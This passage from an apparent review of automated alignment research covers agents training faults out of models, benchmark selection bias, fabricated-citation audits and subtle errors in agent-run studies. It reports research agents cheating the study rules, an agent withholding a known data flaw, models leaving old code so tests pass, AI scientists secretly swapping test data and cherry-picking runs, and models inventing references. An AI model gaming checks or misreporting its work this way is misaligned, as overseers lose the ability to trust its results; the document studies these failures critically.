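The follow-up study has better protection against this problem. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to train ten common faults out of small open models with two to seven billion parameters. They later retitled the study more modestly as *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. All ten faults have public benchmarks, so no person has to judge whether a fix worked. Chen and colleagues chose them partly for that reason, because Bowkis and colleagues' case against automation is mainly about tasks that people judge badly.

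For each fault, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five AARs, all copies of Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An AAR would read the survey and a shared leaderboard, choose a method and write it up as a short paper. Other copies of Claude checked that the code obeyed the rules and did what the paper described. The most important rule barred the AAR from using its own answers, or those of any stronger model, as training data. The method then had about 30 minutes on one GPU to train the target model, and a separate program scored the result.

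The score resembles the PGR. For each benchmark,

gap closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before).

Every fault had three to five benchmarks, and the AARs tried to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each. With three benchmarks, this is the cube root of the product of the three shares. A method that closes 80%, 50% and 20% of the gaps scores 43%, but one that closes 80%, 50% and 0% scores zero, so an agent can't score well by doing very well on one benchmark and ignoring another.

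The winning method for reducing deception is an example of what the agents produced. The target model answered questions correctly when asked plainly, but gave false answers if the user offered a tip for hearing what they wanted to hear. The method collects the model's answers to the plain questions and trains it to give the same answers under pressure. It also includes pairs of examples that are identical except that one contains a true statement and the other a false one, so that the model learns to correct falsehoods rather than simply contradict whatever the user adds.

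The table shows how much of the gap the best method closed for each fault. The last column gives the best human idea that passed the same checks, and a dash means nobody proposed one.

| Fault | What the model does | Best AAR method | Human ideas | Best valid human idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for the goal | 96% | 5 | 0% |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false under pressure | 82% | 6 | 51% |
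| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data | 79% | 3 | 2% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with disguised harmful requests | 67% | 7 | 10% |
| Social bias | Writes differently about different groups | 60% | 4 | 0% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information | 57% | – | – |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful actions for needless advantage | 41% | 1 | 0% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims its source doesn't support | 40% | – | – |
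| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% | – | – |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to the user's opinion | 26% | 4 | 12% |

The AARs had to finish each paper before training started, and the system then froze the text. This is similar to preregistration in medicine and psychology, where researchers publish their hypothesis before they collect data. It stops an agent from making up a reason for a method after seeing that it worked, but it doesn't show that the stated reason is correct. Some of the 1,601 methods will work for reasons unrelated to those given in their papers, and finding out which ones would take further experiments.

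Another Claude model reviewed the records of all 1,601 attempts, including the agents' written reasoning, and found cheating in 39 of them (2.4%). One of these reached the top three on its leaderboard, but none became a reported result. The true rate could be higher, because the reviewing model may have missed some cheating. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the review caught most of it, since Opus 4.8 still tends to mention such attempts in its reasoning, but expects that future models may not.

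### Picking the winner from 150 noisy scores

Each AAR figure in the table is the score of the best method the agents tried, and for most faults they tried between 150 and 220. Choosing the top scorer makes it look better than it is, even if each score was obtained honestly.

Suppose 150 methods have no effect, and the benchmark has 200 questions, of which the model gets half right. By chance alone, the measured scores will vary with a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. The highest of 150 such scores will be, on average, about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, which is 9 points here. The "best" method would appear to raise the score from 50% to 59% and close 18% of the gap, but anyone who tested it again would most likely find no effect.

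Real methods have the same problem to a lesser degree. The winner is usually a good method that also got lucky, so its score overstates how good it is. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this in their own comparison with people. Their geometric mean helps, because a useless method would need luck on every benchmark at once, and luck could not plausibly bring such a method to 82%. But luck might add several points to a smaller result, such as the 26% for sycophancy, and it could easily change the order of the methods near the top.

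For each fault, the researchers kept one benchmark hidden from the agents so that they could test the winning method on something that played no part in choosing it. The top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten faults. If these methods had no effect, each would have roughly an even chance of beating the untrained model, and all ten would do so about once in a thousand tries. This seems like good evidence that the methods work to some extent.

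Chen and colleagues next took the leading method with the best score on the hidden benchmark and tested it on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger and with Petri, a tool for the kind of automated auditing described earlier. Because they had used the benchmark to choose the method, Petri provides the cleanest test. The trained models behaved better than the untrained ones for almost every fault and conversation length.

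For two faults, the researchers also audited lower-ranked methods on the leaderboard. Petri's judge rates the worst behaviour in a conversation from 1 to 10, and lower scores are safer.

| | Untrained | Near the bottom | 10th percentile | Middle | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 7.5 | 8.1 | 7.0 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| Prompt injection | 8.7 | 7.8 | 5.6 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

On deception, the winning method did no better than one from the middle of the leaderboard. We would expect this if the score gains between the middle and the top came mostly from luck and tricks specific to the benchmarks. Or the winner may be better by a margin too small to detect with 100 audits per method. Chen and colleagues leave the question open because four methods for each of two faults are too few to answer it.

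In the audits, the deception score fell from 7.5 to 5.7, which closes 28% of the distance to a perfect score of 1, whereas the same method closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks. For prompt injection, the figures are 86% in the audit and 79% on the benchmarks. The two scales aren't strictly comparable, since the audit counts only the worst moment in a conversation with someone trying to cause trouble. Still, a person who saw only the benchmark results would think that both faults were mostly fixed, and for deception that seems wrong.

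### Thirty ideas from 28 researchers

For the human side of the comparison, 28people with an average of 2.5 years in technical AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten faults. Each had written a paper on at least one of the ten. They had up to eight hours per idea and could use AI assistants to find papers and write up the idea, but the idea had to be their own. Chen and colleagues then implemented each idea, trained the target model three times with different random seeds and scored it as they had scored the agents' methods.

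The researchers never saw how their ideas performed, so they couldn't improve them. This matters a lot in machine learning, where a good idea with the wrong settings often does nothing. The best human proposal for deception describes its settings as starting values to tune, and it uses the same core mechanism as the agents' winning method. A large part of the difference between 51% and 82% could therefore come from trial and error.

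On deception, a team of five agents worked for 9.7 hours before any of its methods beat the best human idea, and on jailbreaks it took 14.5 hours. The average over all seven faults was 6.4 hours, but on three of them no valid human idea scored above zero. Until then, the agents' experiments on deception and jailbreaks had produced nothing better than what one person wrote down without running any. But the agents were cheaper. An AAR costs about $4 an hour in model use, so the team's 9.7 hours on deception cost roughly $200 plus the GPUs, while a single human idea could cost $1,200 at the $150 an hour the study paid.

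Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) presents its result in a way that makes the difference between automated and human researchers look bigger. Its chart for deception shows 85% for the automated researchers and 20% for the human ones. The 85% averages the best method from each of several runs, while the 20% averages all six human ideas. Comparing best with best gives 82% against 51%. According to the post's text, Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, which fits neither pair of numbers. That figure does fit a comparison with a human idea that closed 68% of the gap but failed the check on general abilities.

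Chen and colleagues see these results as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. They don't treat the results as a direct contest, and they note that researchers at leading laboratories, with more time and resources, might have done better than their participants.

In a further test, thirty runs in which agents started from a human idea did about as well as thirty that didn't. Agents in both groups had read the same survey of published research, nearly all of it presumably written by people, so the test shows only that one additional human idea made no detectable difference, not that human ideas add nothing.

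### A check that misses ten-point drops

Training a fault out of a model can damage the model in other ways, so every method had to pass tests of general knowledge, school mathematics and instruction-following. A method failed only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval lay entirely below the untrained model's. The instruction-following test uses 200 prompts whose requirements a program can check, such as a word limit. With 200 prompts, each interval extends about six points in either direction, so this test detects only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points.

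Instruction-following got worse for all ten faults. For five of them, including deception and jailbreaks, it fell by 9.5 to 12.0 points. Chen and colleagues report this in an appendix and explain that the check rules out a collapse in abilities but doesn't show that they are unchanged.

That explanation is correct, but the evidence of harm is stronger than "within the confidence interval" suggests. Two intervals can overlap even when the difference between them is statistically significant. If the intervals are equally wide, the drop needed for significance in a direct test of the difference is only 1/√2 times the drop needed under the overlap rule, or 8 to 9 points here. All five large drops are significant by that standard. Ten declines out of ten would also be very unlikely if the methods had no effect on instruction-following, although the ten aren't fully independent, since they share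 prompts and some share a target model.

The scoring probably explains this. The agents tried hundreds of methods and got credit for safety but no penalty for damage below the threshold, so methods that gave up some instruction-following for a higher safety score would tend to win. A similar pattern appears in two week-long runs on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, where one of the checks was for refusing harmless requests. The winner for the 32-billion-parameter model had a headline score of 21.6 and passed that check with no margin. Another submission scored 48.0 but refused too many harmless requests. The winner for the 72-billion-parameter model passed by a thousandth of a point. A search this thorough tends to select a method whose side effects are close to the allowed limit.

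The hypothetical honesty experiment described earlier had the same weakness, since it had no limit set in advance on how often the model could decline to answer. The real study had such a limit, and its check for excessive refusals worked as intended. A tighter check on instruction-following would mostly have required more prompts.

### Claude Sonnet 5 trains Claude Opus 4.8

AI companies are most interested in whether a current model could help align its successor. To test this, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet received most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Sonnet could only create training data, not new training methods. In about 60 hours it tested more than 50 training sets, and the best one closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score in a Petri audit of all ten faults. The released Opus 4.8, which had the full production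 training, closed 72%. Sonnet's best set had only about 2,400 examples, built from simple templates and public datasets.

This result is striking, particularly since Anthropic's own method didn't do much better, but the two numbers may be less comparable than they look. Sonnet was trying to improve the score on Petri, the same audit used to test the result, and the 65% is the best of dozens of attempts. Production training presumably wasn't a search for the highest Petri score, and it has to address much more than these ten faults. When Anthropic calls the winning data roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure, it is comparing a fix for ten measured problems with an attempt to align the model in general.

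The experiment also provides little evidence so far about weaker models supervising much stronger ones, because Sonnet 5 and the early Opus score similarly (156 and 158) on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. The researchers did not test whether the improvements survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks, which can change a model's behaviour considerably.

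### Similar projects and the choice of benchmarks

Both teams released their code, but no independent group seems to have repeated either experiment by early December 2026. The most similar studies are smaller. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) had already built an agent that fixes a fault from a single example, although it follows a fixed pipeline and doesn't invent methods. On a public sycophancy benchmark, it cut a seven-billion-parameter model's failure rate from 68% to 42%. It helped a second model much less, because that model lost its general skills so easily that the agent used 85% of the training data to preserve them. *A3* was also an Anthropic fellows' project, so it isn't independent evidence.

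In *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, a study from outside Anthropic, Skye and Eam (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT 6.1 Sol 12 hours to restore the safety of a Gemma model whose refusals had been removed. The agent could test its work on 338 questions as often as it liked, and the researchers used another 337 only after it had committed to a final version. This avoids selection bias with little extra work. However, both sets came from the same two public benchmarks, so a good score on the second set would show that the agent hadn't just been lucky, but not that the model had become safer in other situations.

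How well the agents' methods generalise depends on the benchmarks they are developed on. Chen and colleagues repeated their prompt-injection experiment with one benchmark instead of several. The winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark, but 2% on one of the remaining two and −12% on the other, where it made the model worse. On jailbreaks, three teams, with eight agents per team, each optimised for a different benchmark, and on average their winning methods barely changed scores on the other tests. Much of the success in the main experiment therefore came from people, who had selected several different benchmarks for each fault and read about 25 questions and 25 model responses from each before including it.

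Agents may be less useful for creating benchmarks. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) examines how people direct research agents to create a benchmark, and concludes that people still play a pivotal role, above all in coming up with ideas. This is consistent with the finding that agents did fine without human ideas, because those agents already had benchmarks to improve on. frmsaul (2026) points out in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* that people also have to decide which scores are worth raising, and that some questions, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models, are hard to turn into a score.

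*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) distinguishes empirical research, conceptual research and direct work on making a particular system more aligned. The weak-to-strong experiment was empirical research, and training the early Opus was close to direct work. No agent in either study was asked to do conceptual research, such as working out what "deception" should cover. People had already settled that question, well or badly, when they picked the benchmarks.

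## Fabricated and misused citations

The agents in the ten-fault study started from a literature survey written by other agents. Such a survey helps only if the papers it cites exist and it describes their findings accurately. Citations are the easiest part of a model-assisted paper to check, because a database search usually shows whether a cited work exists. There is therefore better evidence about citation problems than about the other risks.

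Suppose the draft on honesty training claims that chatbots trained to admit ignorance also resist pressure from users, and cites a paper in support. Four things can be wrong with the citation. The paper may not exist. It may exist under a different title or with different authors, because the model invented some of the details. It may be real and cited with the correct title and authors but have found something else, for instance that the chatbots simply declined more questions. Or it may support the claim, while the draft leaves out three equally good papers that found no effect.

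A fabricated citation refers to a work that doesn't exist or gives invented details for a real one. Citations can also misuse real work, either by attaching it to claims it doesn't support or by presenting a slanted selection of papers. Misuse is harder to find because someone has to read a paper to check whether it supports a claim, and has to know which papers are missing to notice a slanted selection.

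### How a model invents a reference

A language model answering from memory writes references the way it writes everything else, by predicting which words are likely to come next. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) describe how this combines names that are common in a field with a plausible title and a prestigious conference. The result looks right because references follow a rigid format. The researchers asked 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science, and between 14% and 95% of the results were fabricated, depending on the model.

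*GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, by Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, reports that a paper accepted at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, cites a nonexistent 2023 interpretability paper by "Nanda, N." called "Progress in mechanistic interpretability: Reverse-engineering induction heads in GPT-2". The named author is presumably Neel Nanda, whose real publications that year include "Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability". Induction heads are also a real mechanism inside language models, and GPT-2 is a real model that people study.

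### Why search helps less with unsupported claims

Research tools such as Consensus and Undermind avoid inventing works by not letting the model write the reference list. Aaron Tay, who heads data services at Singapore Management University's library, describes one such design. The tool retrieves real papers and labels them R1, R2 and so on, and the model drafts an answer using those labels. An ordinary program then checks every label against the retrieved papers, has the model try again if one doesn't match, and fills in the references.

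Tay ran 100 references from the two tools through a checker. It flagged seven as suspicious, but all were real works with faulty catalogue data. This is encouraging, but finding no fabrications in a sample of this size is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, which is higher than the rates in most of the published literature.

The program can confirm that the tool retrieved R1, but not that R1 supports the sentence next to it. *MagTrace* (2026) tested a model that reported the magnetic order of materials and cited papers as evidence, with and without search. For a quarter of the checkable answers the model gave from memory, the researchers couldn't find any of the cited titles. When the model answered from memory and cited a real paper with an abstract, the abstract contradicted the claim in 17% of cases, compared with 5% after a single search and 7% when the model worked as a full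 agent.

So search helped with unsupported claims too. But the model also cited far more papers when it could search, and the single-search version produced 65 contradicted citations in total, compared with 21 for the version without search.

The problem looks larger in *OpenBioRQ* (2026), which tests agents on unsolved biomedical questions. Almost all the works the agents cited were real. A judge model rated 4,649 of these citations, classifying 37% as fully supporting the claim, 47% as partly supporting it, and 16% as pointing to the wrong paper. A second judge put the share of wrong papers at 11%. Both studies measure model output before an author has edited it, so the rates in published papers may well be lower.

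Software can help find unsupported claims, but not reliably. *RefVerifier* (2026) describes a tool that downloads the cited papers and looks for the evidence in them. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) shows that artificial tests can overstate how well such tools work. A threshold that caught 90% of artificial mismatches, made by pairing a claim with an irrelevant passage from the same paper, caught only 37% of the claims that people had labelled as unsupported. Miscited papers are usually about the right subject, which makes the mismatch harder to see.

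The results on automated alignment research could easily be miscited this way. A later paper could cite Chen and colleagues' 82% benchmark result as evidence that agents can remove most deception from a model, although the audit showed a much smaller improvement. Checking that the cited paper exists and reports the 82% figure would not catch the error.

### Four audits

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, looked up the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Some real works have no match in the databases, because they are obscure or the software garbled the title. Zhao and colleagues therefore measured how often titles went unmatched before ChatGPT and attributed the later excess to language models, without labelling any particular reference as fake. They estimate that the four collections they studied gained 146,932 fabricated citations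 in 2025, assuming the trend up to August continued through December.

They consider this a lower bound, partly because their method ignores invented authors when the title is real. It also accepts any title that Google Scholar shows several papers have cited, so it can miss an invented work that has spread. *sciwrite-lint* (2026) mentions one fabricated citation that Xu and colleagues found in 16 independent papers.

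In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) audited accepted papers from three machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) and one computer security conference (USENIX Security). Their program, RefChecker, looks up each reference in several databases and then searches the web for any it couldn't find. They counted only references to works that don't exist and author lists that are substantially wrong, not mistakes in the year or venue.

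Shmatko and colleagues at GPTZero, an AI-detection company, scanned 4,841 papers from NeurIPS 2025 and published 100 fabricated citations that a person had confirmed. Their article gives the number of affected papers as both 51 and 53. GPTZero sells a citation checker and ICLR has hired it to screen submissions, so it has an interest in the problem looking serious. However, it listed every fabricated citation with a comment, so anyone can look them up.

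In a letter to *The Lancet*, Maxim Topaz and colleagues reported that 4,046 of the 97.1 million references they examined in biomedical papers had titles that match no publication, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*. The share of papers with at least one such reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, as Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) also reports.

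| Audit | Papers | Counts invented authors of real works? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | arXiv, August 2025 | No | 0.39% of references |
| Russinovich and colleagues | NeurIPS and USENIX Security, 2025 | Yes | About 5% of papers have at least two |
| Shmatko and colleagues | NeurIPS, 2025 | Yes | 1.1% of papers have at least one |
| Topaz and colleagues | Biomedical journals, early 2026 | No | 0.36% of papers have at least one |

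The counts from the two audits of NeurIPS 2025 differ by a factor of at least four or five. GPTZero's figure is probably too low, since the company says it found hundreds of fabricated citations and published only 100. RefChecker's count may be somewhat too high, because it covers "likely" fabrications.

The gap is even larger in biomedicine. Zhao and colleagues estimate that PubMed Central, an archive of journal articles, gained 8,140 fabricated citations in August 2025 alone. That is twice as many as Topaz and colleagues found in the open-access part of the same archive over more than three years. One likely reason, which Practical Neurology lists among the limitations, is that Topaz and colleagues left out references without a PubMed identifier, which a model often omits when it invents a paper. Topaz and colleagues also estimated that 91% of their flags were correct, but did not estimate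 how many fabrications they missed. Their figures are good evidence that fabrication rose steeply, but they don't reliably measure its current level.

### From references to papers

Fewer than one in 200 references on arXiv is fabricated by Zhao and colleagues' estimate, yet one in twenty NeurIPS papers has at least two. These figures are compatible because a paper has many references. The arXiv papers in their sample have about 30 each, and 30 × 0.39% comes to roughly 12 fabricated citations per 100 papers. If they were scattered at random, the share of papers with at least one would be

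1 − (1 − 0.0039)³⁰ ≈ 11%.

They aren't scattered at random, since an author who leaves one unchecked has often left others unchecked too. In general,

share of papers affected = fabricated citations per paper / average number in an affected paper.

Twelve faulty citations per 100 papers would affect 6% of papers if each affected paper had two, but only about 1% if each had ten. The same rate per reference could therefore come from many slightly careless teams or a few very careless ones.

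The audits suggest something in between. GPTZero's 100 citations were in about 50 papers, with 13 in a single paper, whereas random scattering would have put them in about 99. Xu and colleagues audited 56,381 papers from AI and security conferences and confirmed 739 invalid citations in 604 papers. Random scattering would have put those in about 734 papers, so they were much less clustered than GPTZero's. Zhao and colleagues also found that the problem is thinly spread. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references have no match rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half have no match rose by only 0.1 points.

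The same reasoning applies to the RefChecker result. If 5% of papers have at least two fabricated citations and the errors are spread randomly across papers, about 30% must have at least one. If the errors cluster in the same papers, the share is smaller, though it can't be below 5%. The true share at NeurIPS 2025 is probably well below 30%, but it could easily be 10%.

The rate per reference, which is reassuring, is the relevant one for a reader who wants to know whether a particular reference exists. The rate per paper matters more for research epistemics because it shows how many teams submitted a bibliography that nobody had checked.

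### Alignment papers at the same conferences

These audits group papers by conference, discipline or journal and don't give a separate figure for alignment. If alignment papers resemble the rest of NeurIPS 2025, about 5% had at least two fabricated citations.

That number could be too low or too high for alignment. Zhao and colleagues found more fabricated citations in the arXiv subfields where authors use language models more, and in papers by one author or a small team. Alignment probably has somewhat more model-written text than machine learning in general, and the interpretability workshop's share of single-author papers is growing, so both findings suggest a higher rate. But the field is small and its researchers tend to know each other's work, which should make fabrications easier to spot. Many interpretability researchers would notice that Nanda never wrote a paper on induction heads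 with that title. The paper that cited it was about how linear transformers run numerical algorithms, so its referees may not have known.

Invented references also tend to credit well-known people. When Zhao and colleagues could match a fabricated reference's author to a real person, that person had 69% more publications than authors cited in comparable real references. The real references in the same papers also favoured prominent authors. This is some of the only evidence on slanted selection of references, and it is indirect, because citing well-known people isn't the same as leaving out contrary results. But in a field where a few companies publish much of the best-known work, a model that favours famous names could easily leave out a failed replication by an unknown author.

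The audits don't cover forum posts, because these usually cite by link. Forum posts probably have less trouble with nonexistent works, since an invented link often fails when someone clicks it. But clicking a link to a real paper won't reveal that the paper doesn't support the claim.

Some authors now check their own references and report the results. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026), a study of when Claude adopts false claims, describes running its first 26 references through RefChecker. The program found no errors but issued 19 warnings that had to be resolved by hand, such as those about preprints that had since been published. The paper adds that the check doesn't establish that every source supports every nearby claim.

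### False alarms

Those 19 warnings are typical of a general problem, which is that real references vastly outnumber fabricated ones. CiteAudit, an open-source checker, is 97.2% accurate, according to The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences*. However, the CiteAudit benchmark contains 6,475 real citations and 2,967 fabricated ones, according to a survey of such tools by *MuninAI* (2026). Almost a third of its citations are therefore fabricated, compared with about 0.39% on arXiv.

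Suppose the checker misjudges 2.8% of both real and fabricated references. In 10,000 arXiv references, it would catch 38 of the 39 fabricated ones but also flag 279 real ones, so only about one flag in eight would be correct. A general-purpose chatbot would do far worse, since The Decoder reports that commercial models such as GPT-5.2 flag nearly half of all real citations.

Xu and colleagues had a better ratio, but they still had to discard most of their flags. Their software flagged 2,530 references, and 16 people spent about a month confirming that 739 were invalid. When ICLR (2026) screened submissions, its system also flagged some valid references, such as a real paper whose title the authors had translated into English. At least three people therefore looked at each paper with flagged references before the conference could reject it, and authors could appeal.

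### What a fabricated citation proves

When GPTZero published its list, the NeurIPS board replied that even if 1.1% of papers had incorrect references because of language models, their content was "not necessarily invalidated". Goldman (2026) quotes the reply in full in *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*. The board suggested that authors may have given a model a partial description of a real paper and asked it to format the reference. At least one case on the list seems to fit this explanation. The *AutoSciDACT* team said that something had gone wrong in generating the reference, and supplied a real paper with the same first author.

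In *Machine learning research is not serious research*, a post on a statistics blog, Jessica (2026) argues that conferences should treat an invented reference like an invented experimental result. Jessica accepts that accidents happen. A friend rushing to meet a deadline gave a model a correct bibliography to reformat, and the model added a nonexistent paper attributed to the friend and several renowned researchers. But machine learning researchers know that models do this, so in Jessica's view those who don't check have decided that getting the facts right isn't a priority, and excusing them tempts others to take the same chance.

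The board was discussing whether the results are true, and Jessica mostly whether the authors did their job, so both can be right about the same paper. A proof doesn't become invalid because the introduction cites a paper that doesn't exist. But a fabricated citation can undermine an argument that depends on it. Threat models and safety cases often depend on citations in this way, and a sentence like "earlier work shows that this behaviour disappears with scale" may be the only evidence for a step.

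Spinellis, in *A controversial proposal for hallucinated references*, regards long reference lists as largely ceremonial and points out that Einstein's paper on special relativity has no references. He proposes that conferences ask for fewer references, each relevant to a claim, and replace related-work sections with a recorded search of the literature. This seems sensible for ceremonial citations, although a reader can't always tell which those are.

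It is less clear how much a fabricated citation should lower confidence in the rest of the paper. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, says that if authors clearly didn't check what a model produced, "we can't trust anything in the paper". There is some evidence that fabricated citations are connected to other problems. Manuscripts that arXiv's moderators reject have several times the rate of fabricated citations found in accepted ones, even though the moderators don't systematically audit references. GPTZero's chief executive told Goldman that around half of the affected NeurIPS papers were probably AI-generated or involved heavy AI use. But *OpenBioRQ* found no detectable association between citing the wrong paper and whether the rest of an agent's answer was well grounded, though its data couldn't rule one out.

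A better test would be to rerun the experiments in a sample of affected papers and in similar papers without fabricated citations. Until someone does, "can't trust anything" seems too strong, and selective distrust seems right. A fabricated citation gives readers little reason to doubt a proof that a computer has checked, but more reason to doubt steps they have to take on trust, such as whether anyone on the honesty team opened the raw data and noticed the 240 refusals.

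Conferences and archives have mostly sided with the critics. ICLR rejected every paper with a confirmed fabrication. ACL, a computational linguistics conference, rejected more than 100 papers it had already accepted for its 2026 meeting, and later decided they would have to go through the normal resubmission process. arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors whose papers contain clear evidence of unchecked model output. Research integrity experts called the policy welcome but hard to enforce, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). Papers that are already published are usually left uncorrected. Topaz told ThePrint that this is true of 98.4% of the papers his team flagged.

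These penalties will probably make fabricated citations rarer. Checking a paper with RefChecker costs about four cents, and the threat of a one-year ban gives authors a strong reason to run it. But they can run a checker without reading the sources. Authors who would once have submitted an invented reference will submit clean bibliographies, and referees will lose one of the few easily spotted signs that nobody checked the rest of the paper.

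## Subtle errors in model-assisted results

Suppose the honesty team runs a reference checker, fixes every doubtful citation and resubmits. The abstract still reports 12% where the correct figure is 30%. Subtle errors like this one can enter at any stage of a study, and what a reviewer would need to see to find them depends on the stage. The examples in the table are invented.

| Error | Example from alignment research | What would reveal it |
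|---|---|---|
| Code that runs but measures the wrong thing | A script counts refusals as honest answers | Reading the raw responses |
| Leaked test data | A lie detector trains on rewordings of the lies in its test set | Comparing the two sets |
| Convenient benchmark or metric | A team tests a jailbreak defence only on attacks from 2023 | Knowing which tests the team passed over |
| Selective reporting | An agent tries 30 ways of detecting a hidden goal and reports the one that worked | The log of all 30 |
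| Flawed proof | A proof that an oversight method works uses an inequality outside its range | Working through that step |
| Conclusion stronger than the results | Six tests find no hidden goal, and the abstract announces that the model has none | Comparing the claim with the tests |

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) classifies the failures of research agents in more detail. Its list includes mistaking a software bug for a discovery, and noticing contrary evidence during the analysis but ignoring it in the conclusions.

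A reader who has only the paper can hope to find mostly the last two kinds of error in the table. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, measured how much other records help in finding the rest. They studied Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two "AI scientists" that can take a research question to a finished paper without human help. For each of four faults (a poorly chosen benchmark, leaked data, a misused metric and selective reporting), they assembled 200 projects, half of them faulty. Where the systems had produced too few faults, the researchers inserted some by hand. A language model then judged which projects were faulty. With only the paper, it was right 51% of the time, which is about chance. With the logs and code as well, it was right 74% of the time, though it wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*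 (2026) gives later figures of 53.7% and 81.5% for the same audit.

The auditor was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model from 2025. A current model would presumably make better use of the logs, but it probably wouldn't do much better with the paper alone, because no model can reconstruct an experiment that isn't in the paper.

### Code that runs and measures the wrong thing

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research describes a real case that resembles the honesty team's script. He had AI agents build a set of "multi-hop" questions, which a model can answer only by combining facts, such as "In which country was the director of this film born?" These questions can show how much a model works out without writing down its reasoning, which matters to anyone who hopes to catch bad intentions by reading that reasoning. The agents' first version gave away the intermediate answer, as if the question had included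 the director's name, so a model tested on it would have seemed better at silent reasoning than it was.

When Greenblatt asked to see some of the data, the agent showed him a nicely formatted sample and didn't mention a problem. When he asked whether there were any issues, it pointed out the flaw immediately. Asking "do you notice any issues?" is therefore a check that takes very little effort, although he has also seen a model treat such a request as a hint that something was wrong and keep asking where the issue was when there was none.

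Passing tests can be weak evidence that model-written code works. Greenblatt asked Claude Opus 4.5 to change how a program ran several tasks at once. The model added new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests all passed because the code they covered hadn't changed.

### Leaks and convenient benchmarks

If test data gets into the training data, a model can score well from memory. To detect this, Luo and colleagues invented a puzzle that no model could have been trained on before, in which a hidden rule accepts or rejects strings of coloured shapes. They then flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random. Even a program that used the exact rule would match only 80% or 70% of those labels, so a score well above that ceiling means that something has gone wrong.

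Neither system looked at the test labels. The AI Scientist v2 beat the ceiling in five of 20 runs, three times with a perfect score, after replacing the assigned data with a smaller or made-up set. Agent Laboratory made similar substitutions in two of its 20 runs, and neither paper disclosed them. One of those two runs scored below the ceiling, so the researchers caught it only because they also read the code.

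In alignment research, a test can also leak information to the model being tested, as with the evaluation file named "scheming_test.py". Bowkis and colleagues point out that models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so a model-written scenario might be recognisable as a test even if the file has a neutral name. This leak would be harder to fix than a filename, because a human reviewer has no obvious way to search prose for a signal that only models detect.

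To see how the systems choose benchmarks, Luo and colleagues offered them 20 versions of the puzzle in random order, under meaningless names, and asked them to pick four. The AI Scientist v2 made 18% of its picks from the easiest of five difficulty levels when it had only the names, and 47% when it also had the best known score on each version. Agent Laboratory showed no such preference and picked the first four on the list in 82% of its runs.

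Agent Laboratory was just as arbitrary in choosing metrics. The researchers gave it two equally valid measures of accuracy and arranged the test data so that one or the other would look worse. When the description listed one measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that one in all 20 runs, including the ten where the other would have looked better. When they reversed the order, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs. An agent that chose honesty benchmarks this way would not be acting dishonestly, but its measure of honesty would depend on the order in which the benchmarks were listed.

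### Selective reporting and borrowed numbers

Both AI scientists also chose which experiment to develop or report partly by its score on the test data, which inflates the result just as picking the winner from a long leaderboard does. Luo and colleagues demonstrated this by reversing the test scores of five finished experiments, so that the one with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 never picked that experiment when shown the real scores, but picked it 49% of the time when shown the reversed ones.

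These systems ran on models that are well over a year old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current agents, but the habit has persisted. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 case study, InnovationEval, in which agents ran many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents' transcripts show that they knew about this, but they mentioned it only in passing or not at all. Without the improper selection, little of the claimed improvement remained.

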